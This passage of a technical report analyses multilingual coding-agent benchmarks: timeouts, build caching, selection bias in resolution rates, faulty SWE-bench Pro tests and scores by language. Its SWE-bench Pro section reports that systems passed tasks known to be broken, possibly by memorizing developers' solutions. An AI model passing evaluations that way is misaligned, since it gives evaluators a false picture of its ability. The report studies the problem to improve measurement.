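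| Java | 508 | 112 | 2% |

Go's position is unexpected because its compiler is fast. The category includes test commands as well as builds, so slow test suites may cause many of the Go timeouts.

### When a correct patch runs out of time

Different tools set different time limits, and some limits apply long before the final evaluation:

| Tool | Limit | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| EvalScope | 60 seconds by default | One command from the AI system |
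| SWE-Compass, with SWE-agent | 10 minutes | One command or other tool call from the AI system |
| RepoLaunch | 30 minutes | One command from the setup agent |
| EvalScope | 30 minutes | The final check of a patch |

For example, a C++ project might take seven minutes to build on an eight-core machine, and its tests might take five minutes in parallel or 20 minutes one at a time. The final check of a correct patch has a limit of 30 minutes.

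| Machine and test settings | Build | Tests | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cores, parallel tests | 7 min | 5 min | 12 min | Resolved |
| Eight cores, one test at a time | 7 min | 20 min | 27 min | Resolved |
| Half the speed, parallel tests | 14 min | 10 min | 24 min | Resolved |
| Half the speed, one test at a time | 14 min | 40 min | 54 min | Unresolved |

Running the tests one at a time may be necessary to prevent flaky failures, but on the faster machine the run then finishes only three minutes before the time limit. Reducing the limit to 20 minutes would make the patch fail in every setting except the first.

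EvalScope uses SWE-bench's x86_64 images and sets Docker's platform to match. On a computer with an ARM processor, Docker then has to emulate x86_64, which can make compilation several times slower.

Running several tasks at once can have the same effect. Build tools often start one compiler process for each processor core they detect. If eight containers share a 32-core machine and each starts 32 processes, 256 run at once. At one gigabyte each, which is not unusual for C++, they need 256 GB of memory. When memory runs out, Linux may stop one of the compilers, and in the log the failed build looks much like the result of a bad patch.

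Time limits can also favor one correct solution over another. Suppose one system fixes a bug in a single C++ source file and another fixes it in a header that 800 files include. If the environment stores compiled files, the first patch requires recompiling one file, while the second requires recompiling hundreds and might time out even if it is the better fix.

SWE-bench's harness logs tests that time out with a separate marker, so a reader can tell them apart from tests that fail, but the issue still counts as unresolved. To choose a reasonable time limit, a builder can time the gold patch from a clean build on the slowest machine users are likely to have, and allow several times as long.

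#### Timeouts while the system is working

An AI system usually has much less time for its own builds. EvalScope's 60-second limit is a default, and the model can request more time for a command. But if it doesn't do so in advance, a long build will time out on the first attempt.

Suppose a Rust project needs four minutes for its first build, but the tool stops `cargo test` after one minute. Cargo keeps the libraries it has already compiled, so the system may get test results by repeating the command four or five times. This doesn't work if one library alone takes 70 seconds to compile. It also doesn't work for a Maven command that includes `clean`, which restarts the build each time.

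An interrupted build can disrupt later commands. If the tool stops only the shell, Cargo may continue in the background and keep the build directory locked. The next Cargo command then waits for the lock and may time out as well. In a C project, a forced stop can leave an incomplete object file that Make treats as up to date, and later builds fail until someone deletes it.

Li and colleagues identified 11 failure patterns in coding agents, including timeouts of important commands, which prevent the agent from verifying its edits. Each attempt to run such a command also uses one of the agent's turns. In *Multi-SWE-bench*, agents often failed by reaching the limit of 50 turns, including on tasks from clap and cli/cli, although slow builds were not necessarily the reason.

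As with the first Java scores, a system that can't compile its changes is at a disadvantage. Two groups using the same model and final harness can therefore get different resolution rates if one allows 60 seconds per command and the other allows ten minutes.

### Saving compiled work

Storing compiled files in the image shortens builds for both the AI system and the harness, but only if the build tool can reuse those files. If the harness copies a fresh repository into the container, every source file may get a new modification time, in which case Make and Cargo recompile everything. CMake stops with an error if a configured build directory has moved.

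**Incremental builds** can also combine old and new code. Suppose a C project has a handwritten Makefile that doesn't record which source files include `node.h`. A patch adds a field to a structure in this header and edits `tree.c`. Make recompiles `tree.c` but keeps the old object file for `list.c`, which was compiled with the smaller structure. The two object files now use different memory layouts for the same structure, so the program can crash even if the patch is correct.

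The rebuild step that Badertdinov and colleagues use for C and C++ can avoid this by deleting the old compiled files first. A clean build is safer for the final check, where a wrong result affects the score. An AI system can still use incremental builds while it works, as long as it can also run a clean build when a result looks strange.

**Compiler caches** are safer than modification times because they use the contents of the source code. For C and C++, ccache stores each object file under a hash of the source, included headers, compiler options and compiler identity. If another task needs the same object file, ccache returns the stored copy. Two tasks from the same repository often differ in only a few files, so they can share most of the cache.

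By default, ccache identifies the compiler by its size and modification time. If a builder gives every file in the images the same timestamp to make them reproducible, ccache can distinguish two compiler versions only by size. Setting `compiler_check` to `content` makes ccache hash the compiler's contents instead. A benchmark should also give containers read-only access to a shared cache, because one system's build could otherwise change the result of another's.

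A similar tool, sccache, supports Rust but can't cache test programs, because building them requires the system's linker. In a project with many test programs, linking alone can take a long time.

**Cached test results** can hide flaky tests. If nothing has changed since a successful run, Go normally reuses the result and Gradle skips its test task. A builder who runs `gradle test` five times may therefore run the tests only once, and a flaky test that passes that time will appear stable. To prevent this, the builder has to force new runs with `-count=1` in Go or `--rerun-tasks` in Gradle.

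**Building only the affected module** saves time but can change the compiler's input. Suppose a Rust repository has two packages, `codec` and `server`, that use the same library, and only `server` turns on one of the library's optional features. When Cargo builds both packages together, it normally compiles the library once with this feature, so `codec` can use the feature too. With `cargo test -p codec`, the feature is off, so `codec` may not compile.

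A patch can also compile alone but not with the rest of the repository, so the harness should use the same selection of packages for validation and grading. *SWE-Compass* lists multi-module Java projects, multi-package Rust repositories, and C and C++ projects with separate build directories among the cases that needed special repairs.

### Storing compiled images

Compiled files also take up a lot of space. In a Rust project with hundreds of libraries, the `target` directory can reach several gigabytes. If the compiler and system packages take 1.5 GB and each task's compiled files take 2 GB, images for the 132 clap issues in *Multi-SWE-bench* would need about 266 GB, since the tasks can share the compiler but not the compiled files. By comparison, Epoch AI's registry holds 2,290 Python images in 67 GiB.

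Without the compiled files, every evaluation has to start with a full build. If that takes four minutes, evaluating the 27 combinations of models and agents in *Multi-SWE-bench* would take an extra 108 minutes per clap issue. For a benchmark that many groups use, 2 GB of storage per task may be better than rebuilding every time.

A builder can reduce storage by moving compiled libraries into a shared layer. Rust tasks with the same compiler, lockfile and build settings can share compiled dependencies, so each task's layer needs only the project's own code. A shared layer may save less in C and C++, where the project's own code often makes up most of the build. Leaving out debugging information also makes files smaller, but can break tests that check line numbers in error traces.

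Badertdinov and colleagues separate reusable base layers from the repository's own installation, which makes their images smaller and faster to build. RepoLaunch's saved containers can also share the layers of the language image they start from. When Li and colleagues tested RepoLaunch without these language images, it built 102 of 152 tasks instead of 120 and needed an average of 31 steps instead of 25.

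The machine also needs free disk space while the tests run. When a build changes a file from the image, Docker usually copies the whole file into the container's own directory first. A small edit can therefore create new copies of large libraries and test programs. If 20 containers each write 3 GB, they need 60 GB in addition to the images. If the disk fills up, the compiler can't write its output, and the build fails even if the patch is correct.

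## Which issues survive, and how that changes the rates reported for each language

A resolution rate covers only the issues that a benchmark's creators managed to build, test and validate. If failed builds removed issues at random, the benchmark would be smaller but its expected rate would stay the same. The expected rate changes when issues that are hard to build are also harder, or easier, for an AI system to resolve.

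### The selection identity

Each candidate issue has a probability s of surviving construction. It also has a probability r that a given system would resolve it if someone had built a sound environment for it. The true rate is the mean of r over all candidates. The benchmark contains mostly issues with a high s, so in a large sample its rate is:

measured rate = E[s·r] / E[s]

By definition, the covariance of s and r is E[s·r] − E[s]·E[r]. Substituting this gives:

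measured rate = true mean rate + Cov(s, r) / E[s]

Suppose that a language has 2,000 candidate issues, half from projects that build easily and half from projects that don't:

| Group | Candidates | Survive | Resolved if built | Resolved in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to build | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 60% | 240 |
| Hard to build | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 30% | 15 |
| All | 2,000 | 450 (22.5%) | 45% | 255 |

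The reported rate is 57% (255 of 450), but the system would resolve only 45% of all the candidates. The difference of about 12 percentage points is the covariance between survival and resolution, 0.02625, divided by the mean survival rate, 0.225.

The bias in this example depends on the ratio between the two groups' survival rates, not on low yield alone. If both groups survived at 1%, the benchmark would be tiny but would still report 45% on average. If they survived at 7% and 4%, which is closer to the yields of a large automated pipeline, the measured rate would be 49%.

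The bias reverses if the surviving issues are harder, making the reported rate too low. Small, old Rust libraries often lack a lockfile and fail to build, but their bugs may be easy to fix because there is little code to search. Large applications usually have a lockfile, and their bugs may be harder. If 30% of issues were resolved in the group with a 40% survival rate and 60% in the other group, the benchmark would report 33% instead of 45%.

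Two languages with the same true rate could therefore have reported rates of 57% and 33%. The identity also requires the tests to grade every surviving issue correctly. Faulty tests add a separate error that can raise or lower the reported rate even when no issue is missing.

### What the filters removed

Kabir discarded about 30% of the repositories considered for SWE-bench Multilingual because they did not build locally or took too long to build or test. The finished benchmark has 42 repositories, so this step must have removed at least 18. A time limit probably removes large codebases more often than small ones, but no resolution rates exist for the discarded projects, so it is unknown whether removing them raised or lowered the reported rates.

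SWE-rebench V2 has the most detailed figures. Badertdinov and colleagues started with 29.5 million pull requests and narrowed them down as follows:

| Stage | Pull requests | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
| Also has a linked issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
| Repository is popular and active enough | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| Setup works and at least one fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 4,006 |
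| Issue text is clear enough | 32,079 | 3,617 |

Only 7.1% of the candidates passed the step that requires a working environment. By comparison, the clarity check kept 78% of what remained.

At the same step, 18% of the repositories survived. If those repositories had an average number of candidate issues, they held about 108,000 in total, of which 38% survived. A large share of the lost issues would then have come from repositories where the setup worked for at least one issue. Some of these lost issues probably had no fail-to-pass test. Others may have needed an older toolchain, because the pipeline worked out each repository's setup recipe at its newest task.

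Reusing one recent recipe favors recent issues, but this may not affect resolution rates much. In Kabir's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from February 2025, the system resolved 42% of issues from 2021 or earlier, 36% from 2023 and 46% from 2024. If age affects survival but not resolution, it adds nothing to the covariance between them. However, the figures include old issues only if someone managed to build their environments, and a model may have seen more of the older fixes during training.

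#### Yields by language

The appendix of SWE-rebench V2 gives the number of candidates for six languages. The text gives final shares for two of them, Python with 21.6% of the dataset and Go with 20.6%, so their yields can be calculated:

| Language | Candidates | Final tasks | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 152,161 | about 6,930 | 4.6% |
| Go | 104,115 | about 6,610 | 6.3% |
| All other languages | 327,533 | about 18,540 | 5.7% |

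Go issues survived more often than Python issues, which is consistent with the strength of Go's module files. Java had 64,805 candidates and C++ had 35,099, but calculating their yields would also require their final counts. These percentages apply only to the March 2026 dataset, because Badertdinov and colleagues report more than 36,000 tasks in a later version of the paper.

Two other pipelines have figures for more of the compiled languages, but the figures come from different stages. The first column shows how many issues the *Multi-SWE-bench* annotators kept after the environments worked. The second shows the share of candidates for which Microsoft's RepoLaunch produced a build.

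| Language | *Multi-SWE-bench*: kept in manual review | RepoLaunch: built |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 128 of 156 (82%) | 78% |
| Go | 428 of 605 (71%) | 72% |
| Rust | 239 of 339 (71%) | 72% |
| C++ | 129 of 169 (76%) | 82%, including C |
| C | 128 of 206 (62%) | Counted with C++ |

The manual review rejected issues mostly because their tests were weak. Among the C issues without a serious defect, annotators rated test coverage too low for 34%, compared with 10% of the Java issues. A wrong patch can pass weak tests, so this filter probably lowers the measured rate for C by removing some false successes.

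The languages rank differently in different pipelines. Java has the highest share in the first column, but it had the lowest yield of four languages in SWE-PolyBench, and SWE-bench-java lost 93% of its issues before manual review. Selection therefore depends on the pipeline as well as the language, so no single correction for Java or Rust would work for every benchmark.

### A few repositories per language

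The issues that remain after filtering often come from very few projects. In *Multi-SWE-bench*, cli/cli supplies 93% of the Go issues and ponyc 64% of the C issues. The other two Go repositories have 31 issues in total, so resolving all of them rather than none would raise the Go rate by only seven points.

One way to measure concentration is the effective number of repositories. If w is the share of a language's issues that comes from each repository, then:

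effective number = 1 / Σ w²

Ten repositories with equal shares give 10. If one of them supplies nearly everything, the result is close to 1.

| Language | *Multi-SWE-bench*: repositories | Effective number | SWE-bench Multilingual: repositories | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 9 | 4.4 | 6 | 3.8 |
| Go | 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Rust | 10 | 3.0 | 7 | 6.2 |
| C | 3 | 2.1 | 4 | 3.4 |
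| C++ | 5 | 3.2 | 2 | 1.2 |

The Java figure for *Multi-SWE-bench* falls to 2.8 if the three parts of Jackson count as one project.

Resolution rates vary enough between projects that excluding one can change the rate for a whole language. Among the Rust repositories, Kabir found that rates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranged from 29% for ruff to 100% for nushell. For Go, the system resolved two of the 14 Caddy tasks and 11of the other 28, so the reported rate of 31% would have been 39% without Caddy. The Java rate would rise from 53% to 62% without Lombok, a tool that generates Java code during compilation.

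### One model on two benchmarks

Two groups evaluated the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 2025, which makes their results useful as a historical comparison. Zan, Huang and colleagues ran multilingual versions of the agents OpenHands and SWE-agent on *Multi-SWE-bench*, while Kabir ran SWE-agent on SWE-bench Multilingual. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals calculated from the task counts.

| Language | *Multi-SWE-bench*, OpenHands | *Multi-SWE-bench*, SWE-agent | SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-agent |
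|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 15.9% (12–21%) | 6.7% | 58.1% (43–72%) |
| Java | 21.9% (16–30%) | 23.4% | 53.5% (39–67%) |
| Go | 7.5% (5–10%) | 5.4% | 31.0% (19–46%) |
| C and C++ | 11.7% (8–16%) | 10.1% | 28.6% (17–44%) |

The benchmark affected the rates more than the language did. Every rate in the last column is more than twice the corresponding OpenHands rate. The order of Java and Rust also changed. With SWE-agent, Java was 17 points ahead of Rust on one benchmark and five points behind on the other.

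The five-point difference is only two tasks out of 43, far too small to establish an order. The 27-point difference between Rust and Go on SWE-bench Multilingual is harder to attribute to chance, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 47 points. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats tasks from the same repository as independent. If results within a repository had a correlation of 0.1, the uncertainty of the Go rate would grow from about ±13 to ±18 points.

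#### Agent and budget

The Python tasks in SWE-benchVerified provide a rough check on how much the agents affect the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 63% of these tasks in the result that Kabir cites for SWE-agent. In *Multi-SWE-bench*, it resolved 45.8% with the adapted SWE-agent and 52.2% with the adapted OpenHands. The 63% rate is about 1.4 times the first of these and 1.2 times the second. The tasks and the model were the same, so the differences come from the agents and their settings.

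For Rust, the corresponding factors between the two benchmarks are 8.7 and 3.7. The agent therefore explains part of the gap but probably not most of it. Its effect could still be larger for compiled languages than for Python. Kabir limited each task to $2.50, whereas the other group limited it to 50 turns, which repeated slow builds can use up.

#### Patch size and difficulty

Patch size is another likely cause. The median fix in SWE-bench Multilingual changes ten lines, and the median for tokio is seven. The average tokio fix in *Multi-SWE-bench* changes 140 lines in 3.5 files. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a few enormous patches can raise an average. The *Multi-SWE-bench* average for ripgrep, for example, is 1,605 lines, although most of its fixes may be much shorter.

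Zan, Huang and colleagues found that resolution rates for fixes above 600 tokens were, in most cases, about half those for fixes below 200 tokens. Even if one benchmark had only long fixes and the other only short ones, the rate would only roughly double. Combined with the factor of 1.2 for the agent, this could explain the 2.4-fold gaps in Java and in C and C++, but not the full gaps in Rust (3.7-fold) or Go (4.1-fold).

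Patch size also does not explain how the languages rank in SWE-bench Multilingual. Kabir notes that Rust had the highest resolution rate even though its fixes changed more lines on average.

The annotators of *Multi-SWE-bench* also estimated how long a developer would need for each issue. They rated 33% of the Go issues as easy, meaning solvable within 15 minutes, compared with 28% for Rust and 21% for Java. Difficulty does not seem to explain the gaps between languages, since Go would then have the highest resolution rate. With OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 48% of the easy Java issues and 11% of the easy Go issues. If Go and Rust had the same mix of difficulty levels as Java, their overall rates would barely change, at 7.5% for Go and 15.5% for Rust. However, different people annotated each language, and an estimate in minutes may not capture what makes an issue hard for a model.

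The type of issue might also affect the reported rates, because Kabir's selection rules leave few requests for new functions. Zan, Huang and colleagues conclude that agents resolve bug fixes more often than new features, but their table doesn't establish this. For Java with SWE-agent, it lists 17.97% for bug fixes, 3.91% for new features and 1.56% for optimizations. These add up to the overall Java rate of 23.44%, so they must be shares of all Java issues. The figure for new features may be low just because there are fewer of them.

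#### Repository mix and test selection

Four Rust repositories appear in both benchmarks: tokio, nushell, bat and ripgrep. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 17 of Kabir's 24 tasks from these projects, or 71%. At that rate, it would have resolved about 45 of the 63 tasks from the same projects in *Multi-SWE-bench*, but with OpenHands it resolved only 38 Rust tasks in the whole benchmark. The choice of repositories is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference in Rust results, although a sample of 24 tasks leaves some doubt. The two groups probably also chose different issues from the same repositories.

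The tests also differ, since *Multi-SWE-bench* requires a patch to pass the full list of tests from the whole suite, while Kabir runs only the relevant ones. The full list exposes more regressions, but flaky tests can also cause more correct patches to be rejected. These false rejections probably have little effect here. Even if random failures caused 18% of correct patches for cli/cli to be rejected, as in the earlier example, removing those failures would raise the Go rate only from 7.5% to about 9%.

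With all three agents, most unsuccessful patches in *Multi-SWE-bench* did not edit the files that the developers had changed. Some of these patches may have fixed the bug in other files, but most would still have failed with a different selection of tests.

### Rates on less selected tasks

Badertdinov and colleagues compared languages under more similar conditions. They randomly selected 60 tasks from SWE-rebench V2 for each of five languages and ran seven models on them three times with the same agent, mini-SWE-agent.

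| Model | Python | JavaScript | Rust | Go | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.1% | 26.7% | 28.9% | 15.0% | 19.4% |
| GLM 4.7 | 27.2% | 26.1% | 24.4% | 17.2% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | 24.4% | 21.7% | 11.1% | 7.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.9% | 13.3% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 2.8% |
| Average of all seven | 24.0% | 23.7% | 21.1% | 13.2% | 8.8% |

Rust is only three points behind Python on average here, where the same pipeline produced the tasks for both languages. On *Multi-SWE-bench*, Rust was 36 points behind with OpenHands and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Python tasks there came from SWE-bench Verified, which other people had built and reviewed, so that comparison mixed differences between languages with differences between datasets.

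The rate for Go is lower than the rate for Rust for six of the seven models and equal for the seventh. These seven results are not independent evidence, because all the models worked on the same 60 tasks and an unlucky sample would affect every model. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% intervals are 7% to 23% for Go and 18% to 39% for Rust. The comparison doesn't include Java, C or C++.

Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 29% of these Rust tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model from the same company, resolved 58% of the Rust tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual. The agents and the tasks both differ. The median fix in SWE-rebench V2 changes 34 lines in three files, compared with ten lines in SWE-bench Multilingual. An automated pipeline also keeps more tasks with flawed tests or unclear requirements than a person who reads every issue would.

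Popularity may be another reason. Kabir chose from the 100 most-starred repositories in each language, whereas SWE-rebench V2 required only 25 stars for widely used languages and ten for rarer ones. In *Multi-SWE-bench*, repositories with more stars, forks, issues and pull requests tended to have higher resolution rates, at least with SWE-agent and OpenHands. Models have probably seen more code and discussion from popular projects during training. SetUpAgent, a 2025 system, extended mostly Python benchmarks to less popular repositories, so this effect can be examined without changing the language.

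Popular projects are likely to have better builds, since a project with many contributors needs clear build instructions. If popular projects survive more often and models also resolve a larger share of their issues, the covariance between survival and resolution is positive and the benchmark overstates the true rate. This is the most plausible source of upward bias, but it is unclear how large the effect is or how much it varies between languages.

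### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro

Tasks can measure the wrong thing even when their environments work. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken and withdrew the company's recommendation to use the benchmark.

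An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and several models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents investigated each task with access to its repository and environment, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Separately, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken.

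OpenAI found four main problems:

- tests that require details the prompt does not mention
- prompts that leave out a requirement that the tests check
- tests that accept incomplete fixes
- prompts that point to the wrong behavior

The third problem raises the measured rate, and the others lower it. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

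A system can pass a broken task. The best reported rate on the public set had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Only 482 tasks were not on the engineers' list, so the system must have passed at least 105 of the 249 broken ones. Weak tests were the main problem in about 69 of these, so the system also passed at least 36 tasks with some other fault. On those tasks, it may have guessed the missing requirement or memorized the developers' solution.

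*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes a separate audit of the whole set. It estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests, some of which require the exact class names the developers chose. If 24% were unsolvable, no system could score above 76% without knowing the answers. The post mentions memorization as one way to pass the narrow tests.

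The totals in OpenAI's audit combine all four languages, so they don't show whether Go tasks were broken more often than the rest. The benchmark has no Java, Rust, C or C++ tasks. In those languages, an unmentioned name can stop the whole test program from compiling, so the first problem could plausibly do more damage there. But the 30% estimate can't be applied to them, because the faults depend on how the builders selected the issues and wrote the prompts.

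### Scores by language in 2026

SWE-bench Multilingual allows a comparison over time. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) evaluated 11 models with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. It appears to reuse the SWE-bench Multilingual tasks, because its percentages fit the task counts SWE-bench lists for them (43 each for Java and Rust, 42 each for Go and C/C++). *SWE-Trail* (2026), a study of how to collect training data for coding agents, reports averages over three runs on SWE-bench Multilingual.

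| Language | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | *SWE-Trail*, best version | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 58.1% | 75.2% | 88.4% | 93.0% |
| Java | 53.5% | 72.9% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| C and C++ | 28.6% | 69.0% | 71.4% | 81.0% |
| Go | 31.0% | 37.3% | 61.9% | 61.9% |

Models no longer always do best on Python. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, GPT-5.5 resolved 78% of 50 Python tasks, a lower rate than for Rust, Java, and C and C++.

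The gap for C and C++ has largely closed, but Go's has not. All 11 models had their lowest rate on Go, 10 to 22 points below their overall rates. For GPT-5.5, the 95% intervals are 47% to 75% for Go and 81% to 98% for Rust.

The four models with the highest overall scores resolved 26, 26, 27 and 25 of the 42 Go tasks. If all four failed the same 15 or so tasks, some of those tasks may be faulty, or they may just be hard. The published rates don't show which tasks failed, but anyone with the individual results could find the shared failures and inspect them. Caddy would be a sensible place to start, given its low rate in 2025. At least half of its tasks have no pass-to-pass tests, so models can't have failed those by breaking a test that used to pass.

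The languages rank differently in other benchmarks from 2026. In *SWE-Nexus* (2026), which composes tasks automatically from test runs, Java has the highest mean resolution rate of six languages, at 37.1%, and JavaScript has the lowest, at 12.7%. On a second measure that gives partial credit, Go comes last at 33.1%.

*LoLBench* (2026) uses long proposals for changes to large software systems. The best agents resolve only 11.1% to 14.3% of the tasks in Java, Go, Rust, and C and C++, so these languages look nearly equal. The average share of fail-to-pass tests that the agents pass suggests something else:

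| Language | Fail-to-pass tests passed, average of 28 agents |
|---|---|
| C and C++ | 48.5% |
| Rust | 46.3% |
| Python | 31.7% |
| Go | 13.5% |
| Java | 6.0% |

Compilation could explain part of this pattern, because an agent may pass many old tests just by making them compile again, as in the `codec` example. This would make C++ and Rust look better on partial credit than on complete solutions.

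Kusama and colleagues evaluated GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, the newest models with published results by language, on the related task of writing tests that reproduce a bug. They used 340 issues from *Multi-SWE-bench*, with 40 to 45 per language. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 71% of the Rust issues, 70% for C, 62% for Go, 53% for C++ and 50% for Java, compared with 83% for Python. GPT-6 Astra's rates ranged from 44% for Go to 73% for TypeScript. All 12 combinations of models and agents had lower rates for Go and C++ than they had overall. Claude Opus 5's rate for Java was 15 points below its overall rate, which is very different from Java's position in *Claw-SWE-Bench*.

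### Skill or construction

The improvement in C and C++ is the best evidence that some gaps between languages reflect the abilities of models and agents. The share of tasks resolved rose from 29% to 81% in about a year, on what appear to be the same 42 tasks. Broken environments or impossible tests could not have caused most of the earlier failures, because later systems passed the same tests. Better agents and larger budgets may have contributed as much as better models.

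The evidence is mixed on whether more training data in a language explains such gains. *SWE-Trail* found the largest improvement over one of its two baselines in C, from 56.7% to 68.9%, although only three of the 300 issues used to collect training data were in C. This difference is fewer than four of 30 tasks, so it may be partly due to chance.

Go's low rates also appear in three separately built datasets. *Multi-SWE-bench* relies on cli/cli, SWE-bench Multilingual uses five other repositories, and SWE-rebench V2 takes its 60 tasks from a much larger pool, so a peculiarity of one project can't explain all three results. But models don't seem to have a general weakness with Go software. *ProgramBench* (2026) asks models to rebuild whole programs, and they passed 38.4% of the tests for programs originally written in Go, 38.5% for Rust, and 27.7% for C and C++. The models could choose any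 language for their own version, however, so this result measures their ability to rebuild Go programs more than their ability to write Go.

Benchmark construction could explain Go's lower rate compared with Rust and Java in two ways. First, Go tests often belong to the package they test and can call private functions. An issue is unlikely to name these functions, so a correct patch may fail because it uses a different name. Second, if difficult issues usually come from projects that are difficult to build, the selection identity implies that a language with reliable builds keeps more of them, and its measured rate is closer to the true one. Rust and Java would then look better than Go partly because their hardest issues were lost when builds failed.

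The evidence for this second explanation is incomplete. Go issues survived more often than Python issues in SWE-rebench V2, and Go had by far the highest setup rate in *Multi-Docker-Eval*. But RepoLaunch built a smaller share of Go candidates than of Java candidates. There is also no direct evidence that the missing Rust and Java issues are harder to resolve.

The same model resolved a larger share of Java issues than Rust issues on one benchmark and a slightly smaller share on another, so a general difference in skill between the two languages can't explain both results. The choice of issues, the agent or the tests must have affected at least one of them, though not necessarily through failed builds.

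Selection is well documented, because benchmark builders counted the issues they lost, and the projects that remain are often few and popular. But a bias in the resolution rates is an inference from those losses. If a pipeline keeps 5.5% of its candidates and a system resolves 25% of those, its rate across all candidates could be anywhere from about 1% to 96%, depending on how many of the missing issues it would resolve. The extremes are unrealistic, but only data on the missing issues can rule out values closer to 25%.

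Repeated setup attempts could supply some of that data, since Badertdinov and colleagues found that repeated attempts produce working environments for many repositories where a single attempt fails. A benchmark builder could run the same AI system on issues from repositories that worked at the first attempt and from those that needed several. If the two groups had similar resolution rates within each language, selection by build difficulty would probably matter little. If the rate fell steadily as the number of setup attempts rose, the builder could estimate the covariance and judge how much the published rate overstates the system's performance.
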